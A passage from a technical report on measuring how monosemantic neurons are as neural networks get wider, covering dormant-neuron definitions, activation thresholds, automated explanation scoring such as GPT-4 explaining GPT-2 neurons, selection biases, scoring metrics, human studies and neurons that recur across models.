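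Some researchers define "dormant" differently. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) credits its measure to Sokar and colleagues but counts neurons whose activation is below a fixed small number, such as 0.00001. This count doesn't depend on the layer average, but it does depend on the scale of the activations. Dividing a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 1,000 leaves the network's output unchanged but makes the neuron's activations 1,000 times smaller, which could be enough for it to count as dormant.

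In one of the few tests that change only width, Sokar and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the width of every layer in a DQN, a standard network for learning Atari games. They found a similar percentage of dormant neurons at all three widths. If that held generally, dormant neurons would lower the monosemantic share by the same factor in narrow and wide networks, so they would not distort the comparison. The result also gives some reason to doubt that width alone causes the increase in dead neurons across the OPT models.

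But the game-playing networks learn from targets that keep changing, which seems to be a major cause of dormancy. When Sokar and colleagues trained an image classifier on fixed labels, the number of dormant neurons fell during training, but it rose when they repeatedly shuffled the labels. In the game-playing networks, more updates per step of play also produced more dormant neurons, and a learning rate four times lower produced fewer. Changing any of these settings along with the width could create a difference in dormancy between two networks.

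Removing dormant neurons during training did not hurt the game-playing networks' performance, so in that setting low activity was a good sign that a neuron could be pruned. This may not hold in newer architectures. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that resetting dormant neurons, which Sokar and colleagues had found helpful, works less well in these architectures. It argues that the size of a neuron's activations in them is often a poor indicator of how much the neuron can still learn.

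### Three ways to set an activation threshold

For neurons that do fire, researchers must decide which activations to examine. Network Dissection examines the top 0.5 per cent of positions for every neuron, so the part of a neuron's range it covers depends on how often that neuron fires.

Consider a neuron that fires on 2 per cent of inputs. The top 0.5 per cent contains the strongest quarter of its activations, and the researcher never sees the rest. For a neuron that fires on only 0.3 per cent of inputs, the top 0.5 per cent includes every activation it has, down to the weakest. (The threshold for this neuron falls to zero, so a program that also accepts values equal to the threshold would mark the whole dataset.)

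Suppose both neurons respond to cats with the strongest quarter of their activations and to cars with the rest, and differ only in how often they fire. The researcher would see only cats for the first neuron and call it monosemantic, but would see 25 per cent cats and 75 per cent cars for the second and call it polysemantic.

Two other common rules are to count every activation above zero and to take a fixed number of top-activating examples. Researchers who ask a language model to describe a neuron often do the latter, as do Gupta and Kumar in their polysemanticity index. The table compares all three rules on a dataset of one million inputs and adds a third neuron that fires on only 40 of them. Each figure is the percentage of examined inputs that show cats.

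| Rule | Fires on 20,000 inputs | Fires on 3,000 inputs | Fires on 40 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every activation above zero | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Top 0.5 per cent of inputs | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| Top 50 inputs | 100% | 100% | 20% |

Only the zero threshold gives the same answer for all three neurons. With the other rules, the second meaning appears once a neuron fires on few enough inputs, fewer than 20,000 for the top 0.5 per cent and fewer than 200 for the top 50. The neuron that fires least often is silent on ten of its top 50 inputs, and whatever those ten happen to contain will look like an additional meaning.

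If wider networks fire more sparsely, as the larger OPT models did, the percentile rule could therefore show polysemanticity rising with width when the mixture of meanings hasn't changed. It can also hide a real decrease. Suppose the first neuron stops responding to cars in a wider network and now fires on 5,000 inputs, all of them cats. The researcher sees 100 per cent cats at both widths and concludes that nothing has changed.

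Using a fixed number of examples avoids much of this problem as long as neurons fire often enough, but it covers only a tiny part of the range. Fifty inputs are 0.25 per cent of the first neuron's activations. That fraction shrinks as the dataset grows, so the same rule would be far more selective on a hundred million inputs.

A threshold of zero counts the weakest response the same as the strongest, so a neuron that responds strongly to cats and very weakly to a thousand other things would look highly polysemantic. This threshold also has no natural equivalent for smooth activation functions. Whether weak activations should count depends on whether they are meaningful and whether the network uses them.

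### Meaning at different strengths

*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* examines the whole range of neuron activations in image classifiers. The method uses a standard clustering algorithm to divide each neuron's nonzero activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest. It then finds the combination of up to three concepts that best matches each range. Because the ranges come from each neuron's own activations, a neuron that fires rarely gets as many ranges as one that fires often.

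Most of the experiments used the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18. In the weakest range, 93 per cent of the neurons sampled had labels that many neurons shared, such as "black or blue or grey". The figure was 37 per cent in the second range and close to zero in the top three. The researchers got the same kinds of labels from untrained networks, so the method seems to produce them when activations carry no particular meaning.

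The meaningless labels had the highest overlap scores, because common colours and weak activations both cover large areas. The average IoU, Network Dissection's measure of how well a label fits, was 0.27 in the weakest activation range and only 0.09 in the strongest. A researcher who lowered the threshold and saw the scores rise might wrongly conclude that the neurons were becoming easier to interpret. An untrained network is a useful null baseline because it shows which labels the method produces without any learning.

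In a DenseNet layer without a ReLU, 95 per cent of the sampled neurons had meaningless labels in the third (middle) range, which contains activations close to zero, compared with 5 per cent in each of the lowest and highest ranges. For neurons that can take negative values, a strong negative activation can therefore be as specific as a strong positive one, and a rule based only on the highest activations would miss it.

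Above the meaningless range, many ReLU neurons became more specific as they fired more strongly. One responded to streets in increasingly specific settings. Others responded to different subjects at different activation ranges, including one that matched a windmill, a closet and an amusement park. A count of polysemantic neurons should treat these two cases differently, because the street neuron has a single meaning that narrows.

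As mentioned earlier, the share of polysemantic neurons was 31 per cent at the highest activations and about 85 per cent over the whole range. Part of this increase may come from testing each neuron more times. If a neuron had a 31 per cent chance of looking polysemantic in each of five independent ranges, its chance of looking polysemantic in at least one would be 84 per cent. The ranges aren't independent, and the full test also compares labels between ranges, so the close match is probably a coincidence. But the number of ranges must still be the same at every width, because each additional range gives a neuron another chance to look polysemantic. The researchers also judged by eye whether labels were related, and they describe their figures as only an indication.

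*Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) used the same clustering method to test whether weak activations affect the network's predictions. The predictions changed by similar amounts for the wider ranges and for the narrow range at the top, so they don't appear to depend on the strongest activations alone. A threshold that keeps only those activations leaves out part of what the neuron does.

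In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) also tested whether different activation strengths carry different meanings, using the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B. They ran the models on texts with known categories, such as sports, business or technology news, and recorded the activations of each component of the model's internal state in the second-to-last layer. The values for one category usually formed a bell-shaped distribution, often with a different centre from the others. The researchers assigned each category a range of 2.5 standard deviations either side of its mean, which covers almost 99 per cent of a normal distribution.

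They then tried to make the model fail on one category while leaving the others intact. In one version they set the chosen components to zero on every input, and in the other only when the activation was inside the target category's range. They zeroed half of the components in GPT-2 and 30 per cent in Llama. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for the target category and for the others.

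| Model and dataset | Target, whole component | Target, range only | Others, whole component | Others, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, news | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia topics | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Restricting the change to a range damaged the target category nearly as much as the unrestricted change did, and damaged the other categories less. In GPT-2 the side effects almost disappeared for encyclopedia topics, but in Llama they remained very large, which suggests that the ranges of different categories overlap considerably. In BERT, neither version reduced average accuracy on the other categories, so the range version could not do better on that measure, but it preserved the model's confidence better.

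Haider and colleagues describe the overlap between categories as limited, but their measurements vary widely. For BERT on encyclopedia topics, 86 per cent of pairwise comparisons between categories showed less than 25 per cent overlap. For Llama on a dataset of emotions, only 4 per cent did, while 42 per cent showed more than 75 per cent overlap. In the early layers of GPT-2, the categories were hardly separated.

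A component can also have different ranges for different categories without being polysemantic. For example, a component that tracked how technical a text is would take low values for sports, higher ones for business and the highest for technology, but it would represent a single graded property. The researchers looked at example texts and found that the subject changed with the strength of the activation. However, this check was not blind, because they had a language model identify the subjects and told it the possible categories and which part of the range each text came from.

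These components aren't neurons in the sense used in this report, because they don't come directly after a nonlinearity. Their bell-shaped distributions include negative values, and they are rarely exactly zero, so one can't count dead components or say how often they fire. The study also didn't vary width while keeping the rest of the model the same. It does support the more general point that the activations a researcher examines can determine which meaning they find.

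## Scoring neurons with machine-written explanations

A language model can read the texts that activate a neuron and describe what they have in common. A second model then uses the description to guess the neuron's activations on other text, and the accuracy of those guesses is the neuron's score. These scores are attractive for comparing widths because they need no fixed list of concepts and a program can compute them for every neuron. But a neuron with one clear meaning can score near zero. A layer's average score can also change with width because its neurons fire less often, the researcher picked the best neurons from a larger pool, or the neurons' meanings are too narrow for the explaining model to name.

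### How GPT-4 explained GPT-2

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2. For each neuron, the procedure was:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on tens of thousands of 64-token excerpts from its training data, and record the neuron's activation at every token.
2. Show GPT-4 the excerpts that activated the neuron most strongly, and ask for a short explanation.
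3. Give GPT-4 the explanation and some text without the activations, and have it predict the activation at each token. In this role GPT-4 is the "simulator".
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This is the explanation score, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for guesses unrelated to the neuron.

Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in their class notes *Automated Interpretability*, give a total of 50,000 excerpts, with 20 used for each explanation. Other accounts give 60,000 and five. Atkinson and Feucht also describe two ways of choosing text for scoring. Random excerpts are representative, but most neurons rarely fire on them, so Bills and colleagues also reported "top-and-random" scores, which they based on a mix of strongly activating and random excerpts.

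A polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation. According to the notes, the researchers used top-and-random scores to check their method as if that problem were already solved, which makes these scores a poor choice for measuring polysemanticity.

Correlation is itself a substitute for a more direct test. In "ablation scoring", the researchers replace the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measure how much the model's predictions change. They divide this by the change they get from replacing the activations with the neuron's average, and subtract the result from 1. A score of 1 means that the simulated neuron works as well as the real one, and 0 means that it works no better than a constant. Because this is expensive, they mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy. (For a prunable neuron, both changes are close to zero, so their ratio would mean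 little.)

Most explanations scored poorly. The average was about 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data. Only about 1,000 neurons, or 0.3 per cent, had explanations that scored 0.8 or more. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, describes most of those neurons as not very interesting.

### Lower scores in larger models

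Scores fell sharply (Atkinson and Feucht say they "plummet") when the researchers explained neurons in larger models. This could mean that neurons in larger models are harder to understand, perhaps because they are more polysemantic. OpenAI suggests another possible reason for the drop, which is that later layers are harder to explain.

Within GPT-2 XL, scores fell from earlier to later layers. If the score depends on how many layers come before a neuron, a deeper model will have a lower average even if width has no effect. Suppose the average score is 0.30 in the first layer and drops by 0.005 per layer. A model with 12 layers, like the smallest GPT-2, would average 0.27, while one with 48 layers, like the largest, would average 0.18. Comparing the models layer by layer would show no difference over the first 12 layers. But comparing layers by number can mislead, as it could in OPT, if how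 hard a neuron is to explain depends on its layer's relative position. A cleaner control is to keep the depth fixed and widen the layers.

OpenAI also reports that models trained with different activation functions had better explanation scores, so the activation function is a confound here too.

### Rare firing

Even with depth fixed, the score can fall because neurons fire less often, as non-dead neurons did in the larger OPT models. Correlation is very sensitive to how often a neuron fires.

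Consider a neuron that is either on or off and has exactly one meaning. The simulator catches 90 per cent of its firings (the hit rate, *h*) and wrongly predicts firing on 1 per cent of the other tokens (the false-alarm rate, *q*). If the neuron fires on a fraction *f* of tokens, the simulator predicts firing on a fraction *p* = *fh* + (1 − *f*)*q*, and the correlation is

*r* = (*h* − *q*) √[*f*(1 − *f*) / (*p*(1 − *p*))]

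| Share of tokens on which the neuron fires | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.89 |
| 1% | 0.65 |
| 0.1% | 0.27 |
| 0.01% | 0.09 |

The explanation is equally good in every row. But when a neuron hardly ever fires, its activations vary little, and false alarms greatly outnumber real firings. In the third row, there are about 11 false alarms for every correct prediction. The average score could therefore fall from 0.89 to 0.27 in a wider network whose neurons fired a hundred times less often, without any change in how many things each neuron responds to.

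Reporting the hit rate and false-alarm rate separately would expose this, because in the example neither depends on how often the neuron fires. A researcher could also compare only neurons with similar firing rates, as long as both networks have enough of them.

If the neuron doesn't fire in the scored text, the correlation is undefined, because its activations don't vary. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes a version of simulation in which a model rates how well each token fits the explanation, on a ten-level or two-level scale. One run covered 400 neurons and about 280,000 token ratings, or roughly 700 tokens per neuron. In 700 tokens of ordinary text, a neuron that fires once per 10,000 tokens has a 93 per cent chance of never firing. As with dead neurons, the average score depends on whether the researcher counts such neurons as zero or leaves them out.

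### Narrow concepts and partial views

An explanation can also be too broad. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* reports that GPT-4 often named a general category when a more specific one would have fitted the neuron better. This could affect wide networks more if their neurons have narrower meanings.

Suppose a neuron in a narrow network fires on every word about dogs, and these words make up 1 per cent of tokens. GPT-4 explains the neuron as "dogs", and with a perfect simulator this explanation scores 1. In a wider network, a neuron fires only on words about poodles, which make up a tenth as many tokens. If GPT-4 again writes "dogs", the score drops to 0.31, although the poodle neuron is at least as monosemantic as the dog neuron. OpenAI notes that some neurons could represent single concepts that people have no word for.

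One control is to look for a better explanation before concluding that a neuron has none. Bills and colleagues raised scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, then letting it revise its explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them. If revision helps the wide network much more than the narrow one, part of the original gap in scores came from poor descriptions of the wide network's neurons.

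Another control is to give the explainer artificial neurons whose meaning is known. Atkinson and Feucht describe such a test of Summarize and Score, a related method. The researchers built text-scoring functions from known descriptions, such as "contains sarcasm", and the method recovered 88 per cent of them. It recovered about 67 per cent when they restricted the text or added a lot of noise. Repeating the test with progressively narrower descriptions would show how much narrowness alone lowers scores.

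GPT-4 also has incomplete information about each neuron, because it is given only the excerpts with the strongest activations, and 20 excerpts out of 50,000 are just 0.04 per cent of the text. Suppose a neuron in each of two networks fires on cats and cars, and each subject accounts for 1 per cent of tokens. In the narrow network, the top excerpts happen to include both subjects, so GPT-4 writes "cats and cars". In the wide network, the neuron responds slightly more strongly to cats, so cats fill all 20 places and GPT-4 writes "cats". An accurate simulator then scores close to 1 in the narrow network and about 0.70 in the wide one, even though both neurons have two meanings.

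If the scored excerpts also come from the top of the activation range, they omit the second meaning, and "cats" looks like an excellent explanation. Researchers can check for this by writing and scoring explanations for several activation ranges, including the lower ones. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) tries to explain the whole range, partly because earlier work had shown that explanations based only on the highest activations are easy to manipulate.

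### Limits of the explainer and simulator

A low score can also mean that the explainer wrote a poor description or that the simulator misapplied a good one. Bills and colleagues found that more capable explainers scored higher on average, but even GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. Larger simulators also did better, though not as well as people.

These limits probably affect the two networks unequally, because neurons in networks of different sizes are unlikely to be equally hard to explain. Explaining and simulating a neuron that fires on the word "school" takes little skill. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or might be counting sentences. If it is counting sentences, the simulator would have to count them too to predict its activations.

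Researchers can control for the limits of the explainer and simulator models by scoring the same neurons with several of each. If the gap between the narrow and wide networks' scores shrinks as these models improve, the limits of the weaker explainers and simulators caused at least part of it. For the same reason, scores for a narrow network from GPT-4 in 2023 are not comparable with scores for a wide network from a 2026 model.

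Bills and colleagues compared their explanations with a simpler predictor, a lookup table of a neuron's average activation for each token. If the table also predicts less well in the wide network, the neurons there probably depend more on context, which is not the same as responding to several unrelated things.

Some evidence suggests that GPT-4's limits don't explain all the low scores. The researchers searched layer 10 for directions that were easy to explain. They started with a random direction, wrote an explanation for it, adjusted the direction to match the simulator's predictions, and repeated the process. The resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for neurons in the same layer. GPT-4 could therefore explain some of what the layer represents much better than it could explain the layer's neurons. This fits the idea that the neurons mix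 features, but it isn't strong evidence because the search optimised the score directly and would favour whatever was easiest to simulate.

### Choosing the best neurons

Scoring can be expensive, so researchers sometimes score only the most promising neurons. This favours wide layers. The 20 best neurons are the top 7.8 per cent of a layer of 256, but the top 1 per cent of a layer of 2,048. If scores follow the same normal distribution in both layers, the selected neurons' scores average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean in the narrow layer and 2.7 in the wide one. With a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.15, for example, the two averages would be 0.43 and 0.55. The wide layer would look more interpretable even though both layers have the same distribution of scores.

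*Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2026) used this kind of screening. Tang, Qi and colleagues trained small networks on top of CLIP's image representations with a method that gives each layer its own objective. For each neuron, they took the 20 images with the highest response and used CLIP to measure how similar those images were. They kept the 20 neurons per layer with the most similar images. A language model then wrote an explanation for each neuron, and two language models judged whether it fitted captions of the same images. Across 430 selected neurons, the explanation fitted about 83 per cent of the time.

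The study doesn't compare widths, and its selection suits its aim of showing that such neurons exist. But the 83 per cent applies to the best candidates, not to typical neurons. The study also used the same images for screening and scoring, so a neuron whose top images looked alike by chance kept that advantage when it was scored. Screening on half of the images and scoring on the other half would remove that advantage, but not the difference between the top 7.8 per cent and the top 1 per cent.

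Taking the same percentage from each layer would solve that problem, but the result would still describe only the highest-scoring neurons. The number of neurons above a fixed score also depends on width. If 0.3 per cent of neurons reached 0.8 in every GPT-2, the largest model would have about 1,000 such neurons and the smallest, with 36,864 neurons in total, would have about 120.

Scoring every neuron avoids selection. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) did this with the method of Bills and colleagues, but cost and time limited the analysis to one of its modified models. Cheaper methods have made full coverage more practical. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that explaining 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with an openly available model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

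A random sample of neurons is often enough to estimate a network's average score. A pilot study in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) collected human judgements of 80 neurons in DINOv2, an image model, and found an average score of 0.556. The researchers simulated smaller studies and found that, on a limited budget, testing more neurons was better than testing each one more carefully. The average had a standard deviation of 0.029 across random subsets of 10 neurons and 0.014 across subsets of 30. These figures imply that individual neurons' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.1. With 80 neurons sampled from each of two networks, a difference of less than about 0.03 between the averages could therefore easily be chance.

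### What different metrics reward

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 ways of scoring an explanation. They begin with a neuron that fires on pets and a dataset of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of pictures activating the neuron that the explanation also covers. Precision is the share of pictures covered by the explanation that also activate the neuron.

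| Explanation | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a neuron that fires on pets, the explanation "pet" ties with "animal" on recall and with "dog" on precision. Intersection over union, the measure used in Network Dissection, is the only one of the three that gives "pet" a higher score than both alternatives.

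The researchers developed two sanity checks from this example. One randomly removes half of the correct concept labels, to imitate an explanation that is too narrow. The other adds labels that don't belong, to imitate one that is too broad. A reliable metric should give a lower score in both cases. Only five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall), and AUPRC (which measures the trade-off between precision and recall).

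Top-and-random sampling failed, even though correlation on representative data passed. Adding strongly activating excerpts solves the problem of rare firing but makes overly broad explanations look accurate. For the poodle neuron, the explanation "dogs" scored 0.31 on ordinary text, because most words about dogs didn't activate the neuron. If a researcher adds strongly activating excerpts until 10 per cent of the tokens are about poodles, while other dogs remain as rare as before, the same explanation scores 0.96. If neurons become narrower as width increases, scores would fall on random text but might not change on top-and-random text.

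Recall has the same weakness. Researchers measure recall when they show people or models only a neuron's top images and ask whether the explanation fits, as Tang and colleagues did. *Beyond Top Activations* criticises this practice in human studies and instead estimates the correlation over a neuron's full range of activations. Its sampling and rating techniques cut the cost about 40-fold.

Oikarinen and colleagues describe their checks as necessary but not sufficient. None of the metrics that passed is safe to use alone for comparing widths, because they too are lower for neurons that fire rarely. For the simulator in the earlier example, the F1 score is 0.90 for a neuron that fires on 10 per cent of tokens and 0.15 for one that fires on 0.1 per cent.

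A high score doesn't guarantee an accurate explanation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) checked whether GPT-2 XL neurons fired on all the text that matched GPT-4's explanations and on nothing else. Even the highest-scoring explanations had high error rates. Some neurons with high-scoring explanations could therefore have meanings that those explanations miss.

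### Untrained networks and external encoders

If explanation scores measure what a network has learned, an untrained network should score much lower than a trained one. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) tested this with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many directions, only a few of which are active at once. The autoencoder's units, called latents, sometimes had explanation scores for language models with random weights that were surprisingly close to those for fully trained models.

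The likely reason is that an untrained network still responds differently to different words. If a latent fires whenever "school" appears, GPT-4 can explain it easily, even though the network has learned nothing about schools.

The result concerns sparse autoencoder latents. Neurons in a random network might score much lower, because each responds to a broad mixture of inputs that no autoencoder has separated. Even so, the null baseline for neurons may not be zero and may vary with width. Researchers can measure it by scoring untrained copies of both the narrow and the wide network with the same text, explainer and simulator. If the untrained copies differ by as much as the trained ones, the gap between the trained networks is weak evidence about learning.

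Some methods skip the written explanation and directly measure whether the inputs that activate a unit resemble each other. A separate, pretrained network (the encoder) turns each image into a list of numbers, and the score is the average cosine similarity between those lists. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, also studied latents and showed that the score depends heavily on the encoder. Of the three encoders they used, CLIP always gave the highest scores, BLIP2 came in the middle and DINOv3 gave the lowest.

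The average cosine similarity between images varied by encoder, from 0.52 in CLIP to 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.07 in DINOv3. Measured from its encoder's average to a perfect score, a raw score of 0.60 from CLIP is only about 17 per cent of the way, while a raw score of 0.30 from DINOv3 is about 25 per cent. The lower raw score could therefore indicate a more coherent set of images.

Using one encoder for both networks removes most of this problem. Using each network's own representations would reintroduce it, because a wide network might place all images closer together, or further apart, than a narrow one. Repeating the comparison with a second encoder would show whether the ranking depends on the choice of encoder.

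Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that needs no external encoder. It measures the similarity of two images by dividing the number of latents active for both by the number active for at least one. This creates a different problem for width comparisons, because each latent's score depends on all the others. Suppose two dog pictures together activate ten latents and share six of them, for a similarity of 0.6. If a wider autoencoder adds ten more latents, each active for only one of the pictures, the similarity drops to 0.3, so the score of an unchanged "dog" latent could fall.

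### Asking people instead

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether people could predict what activates individual neurons. It compared nine image models, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Their training sets ranged from about one million to 400 million images.

Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images activated it more. The researchers randomly selected 84 neurons from each model, and 30 people judged each neuron. The study collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed its quality checks.

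People chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time when the examples were natural images, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. ConvNeXt and the vision transformer did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest model. Synthetic images designed to activate the neuron strongly were less helpful than natural ones for every model.

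Firing rates may be one reason these scores stayed level while explanation scores fell in larger language models. Each trial pairs a strongly activating image with a weakly activating one, so a neuron that rarely fires is not at a disadvantage. Zimmermann and colleagues found no meaningful relation between how sparsely a neuron activated and how well people understood it.

The task was also as easy as possible, because the two new images came from the extremes of the neuron's range. When they used slightly less extreme images, at the 99th percentile of activation, performance fell dramatically. They tried this with only two models, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and another trained with CLIP. In a comparison of widths, a harder task like this would make firing rates matter again. If a neuron fires on fewer than 1 per cent of images, the supposedly strong image at the 99th percentile doesn't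 activate it at all, and people can only guess.

The study offers only limited evidence about width. Its closest width comparison is between ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50, and the other models also differ in depth, design or training. Some of the sampled units came from normalisation layers or from the outputs of skip connections, so they aren't all neurons in the strict sense. The researchers also chose a layer first and then a neuron within it, so a neuron in a layer of 256 was eight times as likely to be sampled as one in a layer of 2,048. This stops wide layers from dominating the average, but it means the average doesn't weight all of a model's neurons equally.

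More importantly, a polysemantic neuron can get a perfect score on this task. If the example images show both cats and cars, a participant choosing between a cat and a bowl of fruit will pick the cat. A monosemantic neuron that detects a subtle texture might score poorly because participants don't notice the texture. Polysemanticity could therefore have risen or fallen with network size while the scores stayed at 80 per cent.

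*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* uses computed measures, including one designed to capture polysemanticity, and reaches a partly different conclusion. It also finds that vision transformers are usually less interpretable, but so are smaller and less accurate convolutional networks. Dropout during training made concepts clearer but increased redundancy, while a sparsity penalty on activations improved interpretability overall.

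## Neurons that recur across models of different size

Another way to find monosemantic neurons is to look for neurons that recur across networks. If two separately trained networks both contain a neuron that fires on the same inputs, that neuron probably reflects something in the data rather than an accident of training. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues therefore expected recurring neurons to be monosemantic more often than others (*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, 2024).

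Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for recurring neurons in language models with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters and image models with about 80 million to 5 billion. Larger models had more recurring neurons, but these made up a smaller share of all neurons. The recurring neurons also became more selective as model size increased, while the other neurons did not. Average selectivity across all neurons can therefore fall even as the recurring neurons become more selective and more numerous.

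### Finding the same neuron in two models

Dravid and colleagues don't match small models with large ones. They match two models of similar size, usually from different families (Pythia-6.9B with OPT-6.7B, for example), and then repeat the process with larger pairs. For each pair of language models, the procedure is:

1. Run about 10 million tokens of the same text through both models, and record the activations of every feed-forward neuron.
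2. Align the activations. The models may split text into tokens differently, so the researchers cut the text only where both have a boundary, and average each neuron's activations within each piece.
3. Compute the correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other.
4. Keep a pair only if each neuron is the other's nearest neighbour, meaning the one it correlates with most strongly.

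This last rule comes from *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), which gave the matched neurons their name. Suppose neurons A1 and A2 in one model both correlate most strongly with B1 in the other, at 0.9 and 0.8. B1 correlates most strongly with A1, so the rule matches A1 with B1 and leaves A2 unmatched. The rule has no minimum correlation, so two neurons with a correlation of 0.2 would match if neither had a better partner.

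For image models, the researchers matched a generator with a model that analyses images, using 50,000 generated pictures and resampling the activation maps to a common grid. To check whether generated pictures distorted the matching, they also matched two analysis models on both real and generated pictures. The generated pictures produced about 93 per cent as many matches as the real ones, and most of the matches were the same.

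### More matches, but a smaller share

The number of matched neurons grows roughly as *N* to the power α, where *N* is the average number of neurons in the two models. The estimates of α lie between about 0.5 and 0.7 for both language and image models. Any value below 1 means that the matched share shrinks as models grow. The language models range from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a 50-fold increase, which has the following effect:

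| Exponent α | Matched neurons multiply by | Matched share falls to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 14% of its starting value |
| 0.6 | 10 | 21% |
| 0.7 | 15 | 31% |

With an exponent of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has about ten times as many matched neurons, so the share of its neurons that are matched is about a fifth as large.

The power laws fit closely, with *R*² values around 0.99. But the longest curve covers only six model sizes, and some cover three, and a close fit to so few points is weaker evidence. The same trend appears when the researchers count only neurons that match across three model families. One exception is DINOv3, an image model whose matches show no steady trend with size. The researchers suspect this is because its training puts extra constraints on intermediate activations.

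Gurnee and colleagues had earlier seen hints that the share of recurring neurons shrinks as models grow. They compared models that differed only in their random starting weights, and used a stricter test. About 4.2 per cent of neurons passed in GPT2-small, but only 1.2 per cent in GPT2-medium. But only about 1.3 per cent passed in Pythia-160M, which has as many neurons as GPT2-small, so the share can differ threefold between model families at the same size.

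### Checking for chance matches

Without a minimum correlation, chance alone could produce many matches. If all the correlations between two equally large models were independent random numbers, about half of the neurons would have a mutual nearest neighbour, so the number of chance matches would grow with model size. Real correlations aren't independent, so the number of chance matches has to be measured, which Dravid and colleagues did with two null baselines.

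The first control applied the same procedure to untrained networks. It produced few matches, and their number did not grow systematically with network size. This rules out the architecture, the random starting weights and the larger pool of candidates as causes of the trend.

Trained neurons, however, can have very different activation patterns from untrained ones. Many are silent most of the time and occasionally fire strongly, which could affect how often they match by chance. The second baseline uses trained models but shuffles the input positions for one of them before computing the correlations. This preserves each neuron's activation distribution but pairs its activations with the other model's activations on different inputs. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained, again with no steady growth. The activation distributions and the nearest-neighbour search therefore cannot produce the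 trend alone.

The matches therefore depend on learned responses to the same inputs. But the baselines don't show that a matched neuron responds to only one feature, because two neurons could match by responding to the same mixture of features.

High correlations between neurons in different models don't show that neurons match better than other directions in the same layer. If random mixtures of neurons matched equally well, the two layers might contain the same information without having any neurons in common. Gurnee and colleagues tested for this by replacing the neurons in one model with random mixtures of all the neurons in the same layer. They counted a neuron as "universal" if its best correlation with real neurons exceeded its best correlation with these mixtures by more than 0.5, on average across the other models.

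### Two measures of selectivity

To measure selectivity in language models, Dravid and colleagues look at which tokens a neuron makes more or less likely. They compare the neuron's output weights with the vector the model uses to score each token in its vocabulary, which gives one similarity per token. They then compute the excess kurtosis of these similarities, which measures how heavy the tails are relative to a normal distribution (excess kurtosis 0). A high value means the neuron strongly affects a few tokens and has little effect on the rest.

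Suppose a neuron's similarities to 50,000 tokens follow a normal distribution, except for 50 tokens that lie ten standard deviations above the others' average. The excess kurtosis is then about 7.7.

In Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, the average excess kurtosis of matched neurons rose with model size, while that of unmatched neurons stayed near zero. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, provide some evidence that kurtosis tracks monosemanticity. They took neurons that earlier research had linked to single concepts and compared them with random neurons from the same layers. The typical concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90 per cent of the random neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95 per cent in OLMo-7B.

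But kurtosis measures how few tokens a neuron affects, not whether those tokens are related. In the example above, the score is the same whether all 50 tokens are about cats or half are about cats and half are about cars. A few extreme neurons can also raise the average. For example, five neurons with a kurtosis of 100 and 95 neurons with a kurtosis of 0 have an average kurtosis of 5.

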